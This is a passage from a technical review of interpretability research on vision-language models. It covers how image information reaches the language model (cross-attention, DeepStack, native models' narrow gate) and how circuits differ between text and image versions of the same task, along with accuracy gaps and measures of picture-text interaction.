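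The image vectors have no layer number in this equation because every cross-attention layer receives the same ones, and the language model's own layers never change them. Each cross-attention layer has its own key and value matrices, though, so it can extract different information. The last token can still get the answer either by querying the picture directly or by copying the image information that the word "square" received in an earlier layer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out that this design also allows a model to connect only certain words, such as nouns, to the picture and leave the rest of its language processing largely unchanged.

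### What is known about Llama 3.2 Vision

Palacios and colleagues tested which cross-attention layers the 90-billion-parameter version needs. The model reached 103.5 per cent of its normal performance with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 switched on, but 39.5 per cent with only the others on. With only those outer layers on, it reached 34 per cent of its normal performance on multiple-choice tests. The other VLMs in the study kept roughly 40 per cent of their scores on those tests without any picture, so the outer cross-attention layers seem to contribute almost nothing on their own.

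This is good evidence that the importance of the middle layers doesn't depend on image tokens passing through the early ones. Meta never trained this language model's weights on pictures either. But the range is wide, so the experiment is better at ruling out the two ends of the network than at identifying a particular depth.

The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision represents a picture of 384 × 384 pixels as 1,601 image vectors. In *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found that different text positions attended to the same small share of these vectors, and that the pattern changed little from one cross-attention layer to the next.

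They used this to discard image vectors after the first cross-attention layer, keeping only those that were in the top 20 per cent by attention for at least one head in that layer. On SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, this kept 52 per cent of the vectors and lowered the score only from 72.6 to 72.1. If all the heads had attended most to the same vectors, only 20 per cent would have been kept, so the heads differ more than the combined pattern suggests. The result is also partly due to redundancy among the vectors. Keeping every second vector, regardless of attention, still gave a score of 71.8, and keeping a random half gave 67.0.

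*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* compared the 11-billion-parameter version with two models that use image tokens, on simple scatter plots. Linear probes could recover a point's correct coordinates from the image encoder even when the final answer was wrong, which suggests that information is lost on its way into the language model. In all three models, including the one with cross-attention, counting accuracy fell from 100 per cent for one point to zero for 16.

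There is little evidence on how this design works internally. The patching in that study covered only the image encoder, and none of the three studies traces a single fact, such as a colour, through particular cross-attention heads to the answer, the way Gandikota and colleagues did for letters in Qwen3-VL.

### Heads in BLIP and LLaVA

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) examined individual cross-attention heads, but in BLIP, an older and much smaller model. They compared BLIP with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses ordinary self-attention over image and text tokens.

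They used causal patching with pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass, and questions that offer two answers. In a second set of runs, they kept the picture but replaced both answers with wrong ones. They then copied in one attention head's output at a time from the original run and measured how much the right answer's score rose relative to the wrong one's. They called a head "universal" if its effect was at least two standard deviations above average on all three picture collections (scenes, states of objects and facial expressions).

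BLIP had three universal heads, each with a different job:

- One in layer 3 attends to the patches that show what a word names. For emotions such as anger it attends to the mouth. It was the only one that mattered for changes to both the picture and the text.
- One in layer 5 mostly does the reverse and attends *away* from the named object.
- One in layer 0 takes attention away from uninformative patches that would otherwise attract most of it.

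Of the 21 attention heads that mattered in LLaVA, twelve mattered only for changes to the picture, two only for changes to the text, and seven for both. All seven did the same job as BLIP's layer 0 head. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that cross-attention heads connect words to the right part of the picture and that self-attention heads do not.

The second half of that conclusion goes too far. The study plotted attention from the answer word in the question for BLIP, but from the end of the prompt, where the model is about to reply, for LLaVA. Gandikota and colleagues later found that the heads that match a word to its place in the picture act at the word itself, so the end of LLaVA's prompt was a poor place to look for them. The comparison also omits the attention patterns of LLaVA's twelve picture-only heads, which are the most likely to find objects. Gaze heads and retrieval heads,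 both found in self-attention models, do attend to the object in question. BLIP and LLaVA also differ in size and training, so the experiment couldn't have isolated the effect of their different attention designs.

### Reading text in pictures

Models that use image tokens also differ among themselves. Most insert all the image information at the input. Qwen3-VL uses DeepStack, which adds more of it in the first few layers. According to Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, its language model's layers 0, 1 and 2 receive features from blocks 8, 16 and 24 of the image encoder. In simplified form, an image token's vector becomes

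$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} + \text{proj}_\ell\big(\mathbf{v}_i^{(k_\ell)}\big), \qquad k_0 = 8,\; k_1 = 16,\; k_2 = 24,$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i^{(k)}$ is the encoder's vector for that part of the picture after block $k$. Details that the encoder's last layers have blurred can reach the language model this way.

Steinberg and Gal asked whether DeepStack changes the depth at which models read printed words, such as those on signs and labels. They took 315 photos, digitally removed the text from a copy of each, and recorded how the internal vectors changed. Principal component analysis then gave them the directions $\mathbf{p}_n$ along which the vectors changed most. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction at layer 17 accounted for 72.9 per cent of the variance. When they removed areas without text instead, the figure was 12.3 per cent. To test whether a model needs these directions, they deleted them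 from every position at a given layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{n=1}^{N} (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{p}_n)\,\mathbf{p}_n .$$

The table gives the layer where this harmed text reading most, that layer's relative depth, and the drop in accuracy in percentage points. All the directions come from the photos of everyday scenes.

| Model | Image features enter | Everyday scenes | OCRBench (mixed text) | Infographics |
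|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | at several layers | layer 18 (50%): 69.6 | layer 30 (83%): 30.8 | layer 4 (11%): 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | at several layers | layer 26 (93%): 62.4 | layer 26 (93%): 20.0 | layer 26 (93%): 72.0 |
| Phi-4 | at the input | layer 8 (25%): 44.3 | layer 1 (3%): 4.0 | layer 10 (31%): 18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | at the input | layer 2 (6%): 75.3 | layer 2 (6%): 69.0 | layer 17 (49%): 29.0 |

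On everyday scenes, the DeepStack models are most sensitive in the middle layers or later, and the other two in the first quarter of their layers. Qwen3-VL-8B is most sensitive at layer 17, almost the same place as the 4B model. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the first layers of DeepStack models are still taking in image features, so these models can process the text later, whereas the other models have to process it immediately.

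The other columns weaken this explanation. In the same Qwen model, the most sensitive layer varies from 11 to 83 per cent of the way up, depending on the kind of text. In InternVL, it varies from layer 2 to layer 17. Steinberg and Gal accept that the kind of text shifts the most sensitive layer, but maintain that the model's design sets the general range.

In InternVL, deleting one direction in layers 2 and 3 cut text reading by 76.8 points, but also cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2 to 15.0 per cent. Deleting five directions in each of layers 19 to 22 cut text reading by almost as much, 73.2 points, but left spatial accuracy at 65.5 per cent. The early layers may therefore stand out because damage there harms vision in general, while text reading may be concentrated in the middle layers, as in Qwen3-VL-4B. The deletions also can't show when the words pass from image positions to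 text positions, because they apply to both.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, some of these deletions improved other skills. Removing three directions in layers 16 to 20 raised counting accuracy from 91.4 to 98.3 per cent. Steinberg and Gal take this as a sign that text reading competes with other visual processing. But their tables give conflicting counting scores for several similar deletions, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

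### The narrow gate in native models

A bigger design change is to train one model on pictures and text from scratch. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) call a model native if it was trained this way, without a pretrained language model or an image encoder trained on captions, and can generate both pictures and text. The native models they study are Chameleon (7 and 34 billion parameters) and Emu3 (8 billion). Both turn a picture into discrete codes for small patches of it. The public versions of Emu3 specialise in either generating pictures or answering questions, so the researchers trained the picture-generating version further to do both.

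The adapted models in the comparison are LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Pixtral-12B, Janus-1.3B and VILA-U-7B. All build on existing language models, though Janus and VILA-U can also generate pictures.

Serra and colleagues compared image and text vectors from 10,000 captioned photos. In Chameleon, the median cosine similarity between the two stayed below 0.1 in every layer. It started at about 0.2 in both Emu3 and LLaVA-OneVision, then fell to zero in Emu3 and rose to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision. They also clustered the vectors without using the modality labels. In the native models, every cluster at every layer contained only image vectors or only text vectors. In the later layers of the adapted models, many clusters contained both.

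When Chameleon answers a question about a picture, much of the information passes from the picture to the text through one token, the marker that ends the picture. This token comes after all the image tokens, so it can collect information from them, and before the question, so every text token can attend to it. In layers 2 to 6 of Chameleon-7B, it receives 40 to 50 per cent of the attention from the text to the picture.

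In later layers, the last image token receives between 66 and 86 per cent of the attention but holds almost no information about the image's content, so attention alone would have been misleading here. The researchers measured content by using photos of 100 kinds of animal and checking what share of a vector's 30 nearest neighbours came from photos of the same kind. The share rose above 0.4 for the end marker but stayed near zero for the last image token. Ordinary image tokens carried this information in the early layers but gradually lost it after layer 10.

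The next experiment blocked text from attending either to the end marker or to all the image tokens before it. Scores on the questions have a maximum of 1, but caption scores can go higher.

| Model | Test | Intact | End marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | questions (VQAv2) | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B | captions (MS-COCO) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
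| Emu3 | questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

Image information reaches the text mostly through a single marker token in Chameleon, while Emu3 depends on that token much less. Serra and colleagues write that blocking the marker does more harm than blocking the image tokens in both models, but the reverse is true for Emu3's answers to questions. This may be because the marker comes before the question and cannot attend to it, so its vector is the same whatever the user asks. A general summary of the image is enough for a caption, but a question about a detail may require information directly from the image tokens.

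The knockout must have disrupted LLaVA-OneVision in some way besides removing visual information, because the model scored 0.00. The VLMs that Palacios and colleagues tested on VQAv2 without pictures still answered about 40 per cent correctly by guessing from the question.

Editing the marker avoids this problem because it replaces information instead of removing it. The researchers paired 20 kinds of animal, such as a flamingo with a great grey owl. At one layer, they replaced the marker's vector with the one from a photo of the other animal, then had the model complete the sentence "This animal is a". At the layers where this worked best, the other animal became more likely than the original in about 90 per cent of cases for Chameleon and 75 per cent for Emu3. The same edit had no effect in LLaVA-OneVision.

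Further training can remove the gate from a native model. When Serra and colleagues trained the native models on another 15,000 examples with the marker hidden from the text, the models learned to use other tokens, and blocking the marker afterwards did little harm. Training on the same examples with the marker visible left the gate in place.

"The Narrow Gate" proposes three causes that may act together: generating pictures as well as text, training from scratch, and using image codes that describe local detail rather than objects. Generating pictures can't be enough on its own, since Janus and VILA-U do so without a narrow gate. Training from scratch and using local-detail codes always occur together in the models compared, so their effects can't be separated. Adapting a pretrained language model to Chameleon-style image codes would help to separate them.

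### Does a single vocabulary close the gap?

Chameleon and Emu3 look up image codes and words in the same embedding table, which might seem to guarantee that the two share a space. Li and colleagues argue that it does. They measure the modality gap as the distance between the average vectors $\mathbf{c}_A$ and $\mathbf{c}_B$ of the two modalities, divided by the typical spread within each:

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_A - \mathbf{c}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/2}} .$$

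Their proof begins with an untrained table in which every row is a random draw from one distribution. With $d$ entries per row, a variance of $\sigma^2$ per entry and vocabularies of size $|V_A|$ and $|V_B|$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{c}_A - \mathbf{c}_B \rVert^2 = d\,\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{|V_A|} + \frac{1}{|V_B|}\right),$$

which approaches zero as the vocabularies grow. With 1,000 entries, 10,000 image codes and 100,000 words, the averages are about 0.33σ apart, while a single row typically lies 32σ from its average. The second step assumes that no layer stretches distances by more than a factor $B$. After $\ell$ layers the gap is then at most $B^\ell$ times the initial one, and if that is zero, it stays zero. A separate image encoder has no such guarantee, because its vectors come from a different distribution.

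The conclusion goes well beyond what the proof shows. Real vocabularies are finite, and with $B = 1.5$, a small initial gap could grow 85,000-fold over 28 layers. The second step also treats the average of a layer's outputs as the output for the average input, but the two are generally equal only for linear functions. Most importantly, the proof starts from an untrained table. Training changes the rows, and the proof doesn't rule out image codes and words moving apart.

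The supporting experiments use DNA instead of pictures, because turning pictures into codes loses information, which would have made the comparison less clear. Li and colleagues added 15,625 tokens for short stretches of DNA to the vocabulary of the language model Qwen3-1.7B. DNA and text vectors overlapped almost completely in the middle layer. The model identified diseases from gene variants with 99.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.4 per cent for the best model with a separate DNA encoder. Some of that advantage may come from training, because the researchers updated all the weights of their own model but only a small set of added weights in one of the main competitors.

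Li and colleagues name Chameleon and Emu3 as examples of the single-vocabulary design, and these are the two models in which Serra and colleagues found image and text vectors separated at every layer. The low cosines alone wouldn't contradict the theorem, since random vectors with thousands of entries are also nearly perpendicular. The clusters are harder to reconcile with the theorem, because if image and text vectors followed the same distribution, at least some clusters should contain both.

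The order of the models is also the reverse of what the argument predicts. Adapted models start with separate encoders but mix images and text more as depth increases, while Emu3 starts with one table for both and separates them further. One likely reason is that a model that generates both has to produce image codes inside a picture and words outside it, so it has to keep the two apart in its last layers.

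Even so, vectors can be far apart and still share a feature. Wu and colleagues' colour edits showed that Chameleon's later layers can use a word's direction at an image position, even though whole image and text vectors are almost entirely dissimilar.

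## Whether pictures and text run through the same circuits

A model can share features between pictures and text without sharing circuits, and vice versa. For example, it can represent "three" along the same direction for a photo of three cups and the typed list "cup cup cup", but use different attention heads and neurons to compute that representation in each case. Conversely, a head that copies content from positions that match its query could work on both photos and text, even if the model represented red in unrelated ways in the two.

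Researchers describe the machinery as a circuit, a subset of the model's components that is enough to perform a task without the rest. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, count one attention head or one MLP neuron, at one position in the sequence, as a component. To test a subset $C$, they run the model on one prompt but give every component outside $C$ the activation it has on a second prompt with a different answer. If $D$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer, the faithfulness of the circuit is

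$$F(C) = \frac{D_C - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{all}} - D_{\text{none}}} ,$$

where $D_{\text{all}}$ comes from the intact model and $D_{\text{none}}$ from a run in which every component has the second prompt's activation. If these are 6 and −4, and $D_C$ is 4, the faithfulness is 8 / 10 = 0.8.

### The same task in two forms

Nikankin and colleagues created five tasks with matching text and image versions. In the text version of the counting task, a model reads a list of seven objects, such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree", and says how many times "tree" occurs. In the image version, it answers the same question about a generated picture. The other tasks are arithmetic with two numbers, naming the colour of an object from its place in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. Every answer is a single word or number. The table gives accuracy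 in per cent, first for text and then for images.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour by position | Facts | Mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 → 70.9 | 99.2 → 67.6 | 86.8 → 74.2 | 73.5 → 68.1 | 97.4 → 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 → 66.1 | 25.7 → 22.7 | 77.4 → 80.6 | 83.4 → 45.0 | 98.3 → 69.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 89.3 → 73.4 | 99.0 → 87.5 | 76.1 → 46.0 | 80.7 → 66.5 | 98.7 → 92.6 |

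Accuracy is higher with text than with pictures in 13 of the 15 comparisons. Nikankin and colleagues looked for the cause of this accuracy gap in the circuits.

Patching every component would take far too many runs, so they estimated the effects. For each component, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two prompts by the derivative of $D$ with respect to that activation, averaged over five steps between the two inputs. They ranked the components by this score and kept the smallest number of top-ranked components that together had a faithfulness above 80 per cent. On average, they kept 7 per cent of the components for text and 15 per cent for images.

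### Different parts that do the same job

Each circuit has components at three groups of positions: the data (the picture, or the text that replaces it), the question, and the last position, where the answer forms. For each group, Nikankin and colleagues calculated the overlap between the text and image circuits,

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|C_{\text{text}} \cap C_{\text{image}}|}{|C_{\text{text}} \cup C_{\text{image}}|} ,$$

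and rescaled it so that random circuits of the same size score 0. The overlap was close to zero at the data, 12 per cent at the question and 38 per cent at the last position, with an overall average of 18 per cent. The near-zero figure doesn't depend on matching words to patches, because at the data positions they compared only which heads and neurons the circuits used.

These percentages make the overlap seem smaller than it is. Two circuits of 100 components that have 30 in common score 30 / 170, or 18 per cent. Unequal sizes also limit the score. Gemma's counting circuit contains 5 per cent of the components for text and 20 per cent for images, so even if the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit, the score would be only 25 per cent. Two circuits from different samples of the *same* text task would probably also score below 100 per cent, and their score would be a fairer upper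 limit.

Nikankin and colleagues used a swap test to check whether the different components perform the same function. They replaced the text circuit's components at the question positions with those from the image circuit and measured faithfulness on the text task. They also swapped in the other direction, and repeated both swaps at the data positions and the last position. Swapping components at the question positions or the last position reduced faithfulness only slightly, but swapping those at the data positions lowered it to the level of random components.

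Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the model has separate but equivalent components for pictures and text when handling the question and producing the answer, and that only the processing of the data differs substantially. A less surprising possibility is that the few components both circuits share have most of the effect on the answer, so swapping the rest hardly matters. Swapping only the components that the circuits don't share would show whether this is so.

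*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026), which compares separate models, reports more overlap. It found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text-only Qwen2.5-Math-7B use many of the same units on reasoning tasks, mostly in the matrices that compute attention keys. But both models were built from the same language model, and the study didn't compare text and image versions of the same task.

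### Feeding later vectors back

Since the circuits differ mainly at the data positions, Nikankin and colleagues compared the vectors there. For each image token, they found the most similar vector in the matching text prompt at the same layer. The average similarity rose slowly with depth and became high only after information from the picture had already moved to the later positions, so on this account the image tokens become usable too late. Gemma was an exception, with high similarity through most of its layers.

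If so, supplying the later vectors earlier should help. In back-patching, the researchers run the model once on the picture and save the image tokens' vectors from one, three or five neighbouring layers. They then run the model again with the saved vectors inserted at earlier layers. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap. It also added 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photos. Repeating the procedure within a run nearly always lowered accuracy.

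The average hides large differences between tasks. For three of them, the gains in percentage points, and the share of the gap that each one closes, are:

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | 2.1 (44%) | 17.8 (62%) | 5.5 (90%) |
| Facts | 0.3 (6%) | 2.4 (6%) | 1.8 (13%) |
| Colour by position | 0.6 (5%) | 4.0 (no gap) | 1.5 (5%) |

The smallest gains may be due to chance, because each figure is the best result from a search over many layer combinations.

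Back-patching also gives the model extra processing, which might help regardless of what the vectors resemble. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, and the gain was smaller in about 79 per cent of cases. But text accuracy on several tasks was already 97 per cent or more, so it had little room to improve. For facts, the control did better than the real repair in more than half of the settings for Qwen and Gemma. The helpful vectors didn't always come from late layers. In Qwen, which has 28 layers, the best source for both arithmetic and facts was layer 11.

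The measure of alignment is also weak because it compares vectors only within the same layer, whereas Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens resemble *middle-layer* text vectors from the first layer on. Back-patching could still help despite Shanbhag and colleagues' claim that image tokens barely change between layers. The cosine similarity they measured in PaliGemma-3B falls to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15, a rotation of about 24 degrees, and a few such layers can change a vector considerably. The back-patching results are decent evidence that some image tokens benefit from more processing before text tokens use them, but weaker evidence that resemblance to text is the reason.

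### Tracing one answer feature by feature

Nikankin and colleagues' circuits are lists of heads and neurons, which don't reveal what each part represents. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built circuits out of features instead, in Gemma-3-4B. They trained a transcoder for each of the model's 34 MLPs. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what the MLP outputs from what the MLP receives:

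$$\text{MLP}(\mathbf{h}) \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_n f_n(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_n ,$$

with at most 48 features active at a time. Replacing each MLP with its transcoder gives a substitute model in which every MLP step is a sum of features.

An attribution graph then records how the features influence one another on a single prompt. Yang and colleagues hold the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at their values for that prompt, so that everything left is linear. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

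$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

the activation of $s$ times the rate at which $t$ changes with it. With $a_s = 2$ and a rate of 0.3, feature $s$ contributes 0.6 to the input of $t$. People then inspect what activates each feature, and merge those with similar roles by hand.

For a photo of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet", the graph runs from a visual feature for planets in general, through more specific ones, to a feature that responds to both the look of Mars and the word "Mars". This last feature contributes most to the answer. Pictures of planets also activate features for rockets and space shuttles, even when they contain neither. To test the circuit, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found with a photo of Earth. The later features and the answer both changed to Earth.

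Yang and colleagues report that features combining a visual and a verbal concept appear only from about layer 20. But in a picture of an unfinished sum, features for numerals were already active in lower layers. The researchers also say they lack a good way to interpret early features, which may partly explain why the combined features seem to appear so late.

The graphs leave out much of the computation. They keep only enough features to account for 80 per cent of the total influence, and enough connections to account for 98 per cent. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into "error" nodes, which have no interpretation. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained their own transcoders on the same model, and these missed an average of 4.9 per cent of the variance in MLP outputs. That is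 a small error for one layer, but errors can build up over 34 layers. A more serious limitation for studying how pictures and text combine is that the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so a graph can include a contribution from the patches showing Mars without showing why any head attended to them. Yang and colleagues also ran their interventions on the substitute model rather than on Gemma itself, and they describe examples instead of giving success rates.

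Damianos and colleagues used transcoders to find the ten image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption. In their examples, removing those patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with SAEs did. Removing the chosen patches changed almost nothing for questions that don't need the picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?", but this is a weak check because removing any patches should not affect such an answer.

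### The accuracy gap in 42 models

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy gap on a much larger scale in *TokenSwap*. They call this difference in scores a "modality gap", a term also used for something different, the distance between CLIP's image and text vectors. They took 1,516 multiple-choice questions from the exam collection MMLU and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with generated pictures, about 4.6 per question, and left the rest as text.

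All 42 models did worse with pictures, by 19.6 percentage points on average. The gap ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. InternVL2-8B's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 29.4 per cent, little better than guessing among four options. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, and the others lost 25.5. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap.

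Two controls on nine of the models help explain the loss. In one, Hua and colleagues restored the words and added blank white images, which made the input just as long. In the other, they replaced each word with an image of the printed word. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the nine models.

| Model | Words | Words plus blank images | Printed words as images | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
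| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |

Longer input made almost no difference to any model. Seven of the nine models lost between 0.4 and 7.0 points when the words were printed as images, so most of their loss came when pictures replaced the printed words. The other two, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-1B, lost nearly everything as soon as the words became images.

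Gemini 3 Flash's gap is small partly because its text score is lower than those of its rivals, and Claude Opus 4.6 scores higher with pictures. Hua and colleagues had used Gemini 2.0 Flash to filter the questions. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew to 7.7 points, though it was still the smallest of the nine models they retested. Some of the gap may also come from unclear pictures. Two people who were asked to pick the intended concept from four options were right for 92.0 and 89.2 per cent of a sample, so a difference of a few points may partly reflect the pictures rather than the models.

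### Late alignment or failed recognition

The control with printed words favours the simple explanation that models often fail to recognise what a picture shows. If the problem were that anything passing through the image encoder becomes usable too late, models should struggle with printed words too. This argument isn't conclusive, because a printed word has only one reading, and its image tokens may come to resemble the typed word sooner than a photo's do. Yang and colleagues' analysis of a hand with six fingers also points to a failure of recognition. Gemma answered "5", and the graph contained no feature for six, only a path from the look of a hand to the number five.

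Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested whether models that recognise an object in a photo can also recall facts about it. They asked each model to name the object, kept only the photos it named correctly, and then asked for a fact about the object, such as the country where a glacier lies. They compared the answers with those the underlying language model gave to the same question in text. Of 14 models, 11 did worse with the photo. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19 per cent, against 30 for its language model, and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 28 against 44, so recognising an object isn't always enough to recall a fact about it.

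Venhoff and colleagues trace the loss to early layers. Language models retrieve facts partly in early MLPs at the token positions of the name. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma-3-12B, which had lost little or nothing, also used these MLPs for photos, but the three LLaVA models in the study did not. In the LLaVA models, linear probes at the question tokens could identify the object only from the middle layers on, which come after the early MLPs.

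They then took 100 questions per model that LLaVA got wrong and its language model got right, and copied the language model's early MLP outputs into LLaVA. This corrected 35 per cent of the answers. Copying the outputs to random positions corrected 16 per cent, and back-patching corrected 13 per cent. The inserted outputs may already contain the fact, so the experiment shows that LLaVA can use the fact once it has it, but is weaker evidence about why the fact was missing. Part of the loss may also come from further training, since LLaVA-1.5 is built on Vicuna, while the comparison used Llama-2-chat.

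Gemma-3-12B allows the most direct comparison of the two explanations, failed recognition and late alignment. Nikankin and colleagues found a gap of 14.2 points between text and pictures on factual questions, but didn't check whether the model recognised each person or landmark. Venhoff and colleagues counted only the photos it named correctly and found no gap, with 40 per cent accuracy for both text and pictures. The questions differed, but the contrast suggests that failed recognition causes most of Gemma's gap on facts. The best evidence for late alignment comes from the LLaVA models, which had far less training on pictures.

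A third cause applies when a whole problem is given as an image. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found that most of their seven models wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter for images than for text, and skipped the working. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems as text and 30.7 per cent as images. When it first transcribed the image and then answered from its own transcript, it solved 94.8 per cent, so it could evidently read the problems. Skipping the working can't explain the gaps that Nikankin and colleagues found, because their prompts required a one-word answer for both images and text.

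Failed recognition is more likely than late alignment to be the main cause of the gap for the newer models in *TokenSwap*, but Hua and colleagues didn't check whether each model could name the pictures. Scoring each model only on questions whose pictures it names correctly would show how much of its gap late alignment could explain.

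## What it means for picture and text to interact

A model can recognise what a photo shows and carry that information to the last position without combining it with the question. For example, a model might be more likely to write "yellow" when the question mentions a banana, and also when the photo contains a lot of yellow. Both inputs affect the answer, but neither changes the effect of the other. This model lacks interaction between picture and text, which has two common definitions. One is based on the function that the model computes, and the other on how much information the inputs give about the answer, separately and together.

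### Additive scores and interactions

Let $f(v, t)$ be the score, such as a logit, that a model gives to one possible answer for picture $v$ and text $t$. The score is additive if

$$f(v, t) = g(v) + h(t)$$

for some function $g$ of the picture alone and some function $h$ of the text alone. If no such functions exist, picture and text interact. The banana model's scores for "yellow" might be:

| | Photo with a lot of yellow | Photo with little yellow |
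|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the banana?" | 3 | 2 |
| "What colour is the car?" | 1 | 0 |

Switching to the second photo lowers the score by 1 for either question, so the score is additive. The scores for "red" in a model that answers questions about the square and the circle correctly follow a different pattern:

| | Red square, blue circle | Blue square, red circle |
|---|---|---|
| "What colour is the square?" | 2 | 0 |
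| "What colour is the circle?" | 0 | 2 |

Here, switching to the second photo lowers the score by 2 for one question and raises it by 2 for the other, which no sum of $g$ and $h$ can do. A quick test for any two photos and two questions is the second difference,

$$f(v, t) - f(v', t) - f(v, t') + f(v', t') .$$

If the score is additive, every $g$ and $h$ term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is zero. The result is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the first table and 2 − 0 − 0 + 2 = 4 for the second.

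For inputs that vary continuously, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *MultiViz*, use a mixed derivative instead. An entry $x_1$ of the picture and an entry $x_2$ of the text interact if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}\right)^{2}\right] > 0 .$$

Differentiating with respect to $x_1$ removes $h$, and then differentiating with respect to $x_2$ removes $g$. If the score contains the product $x_1 x_2$, that term's mixed derivative is 1. CLIP's score is built from products of image and text entries, so it contains interactions even though its two encoders never exchange information.

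The derivative can also show which part of a picture interacts with a word. In one photo, the mixed derivatives for the word "birds" were largest in the regions showing the birds. In a small test, with only three people in each condition, participants tried to guess the answers of LXMERT, a vision-language model from 2019. They were right 55 per cent of the time when they saw only how important each part of the picture and the text was by itself, and 65 per cent when they also saw the interactions.

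The derivative test, which *MultiViz* presents as necessary and sufficient, is so only for smooth functions. A neuron that computes $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ has a mixed derivative of zero everywhere except along the line where the function bends. But when each input changes from 0 to 1, its second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so it does combine its inputs. The second difference is therefore the safer test for networks with neurons like this.

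### Removing the interactions from a model

Finding an interaction doesn't show that it helps the model, so a more useful question is whether a model's interactions make its answers more accurate. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, answered it by replacing a trained model's scores with the closest additive ones. They call the method empirical multimodally-additive function projection, or EMAP. For $N$ pictures and their $N$ texts, it runs the model on all $N^2$ combinations, including mismatched ones, and computes

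$$\hat f(v_i, t_j) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f(v_i, t_k)}_{\text{average for the picture}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} f(v_k, t_j)}_{\text{average for the text}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k,l} f(v_k, t_l)}_{\text{overall average}} .$$

In the "yellow" table, the average is 2.5 for the banana question, 2 for the first photo and 1.5 overall, so the new score for that pair is 2.5 + 2 − 1.5 = 3, the same as the old one. The other three scores also stay the same, so there was no interaction to remove. In the "red" table, every row, every column and the whole table average 1, so every new score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which means the differences between the old scores came entirely from interaction.

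Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive scores come closer to the original ones in squared difference over all $N^2$ combinations. The sum of the picture part and the text part is unique, although a constant can move from one part to the other. When there are several possible answers, EMAP handles each answer's scores separately, and the prediction is again the answer with the highest score.

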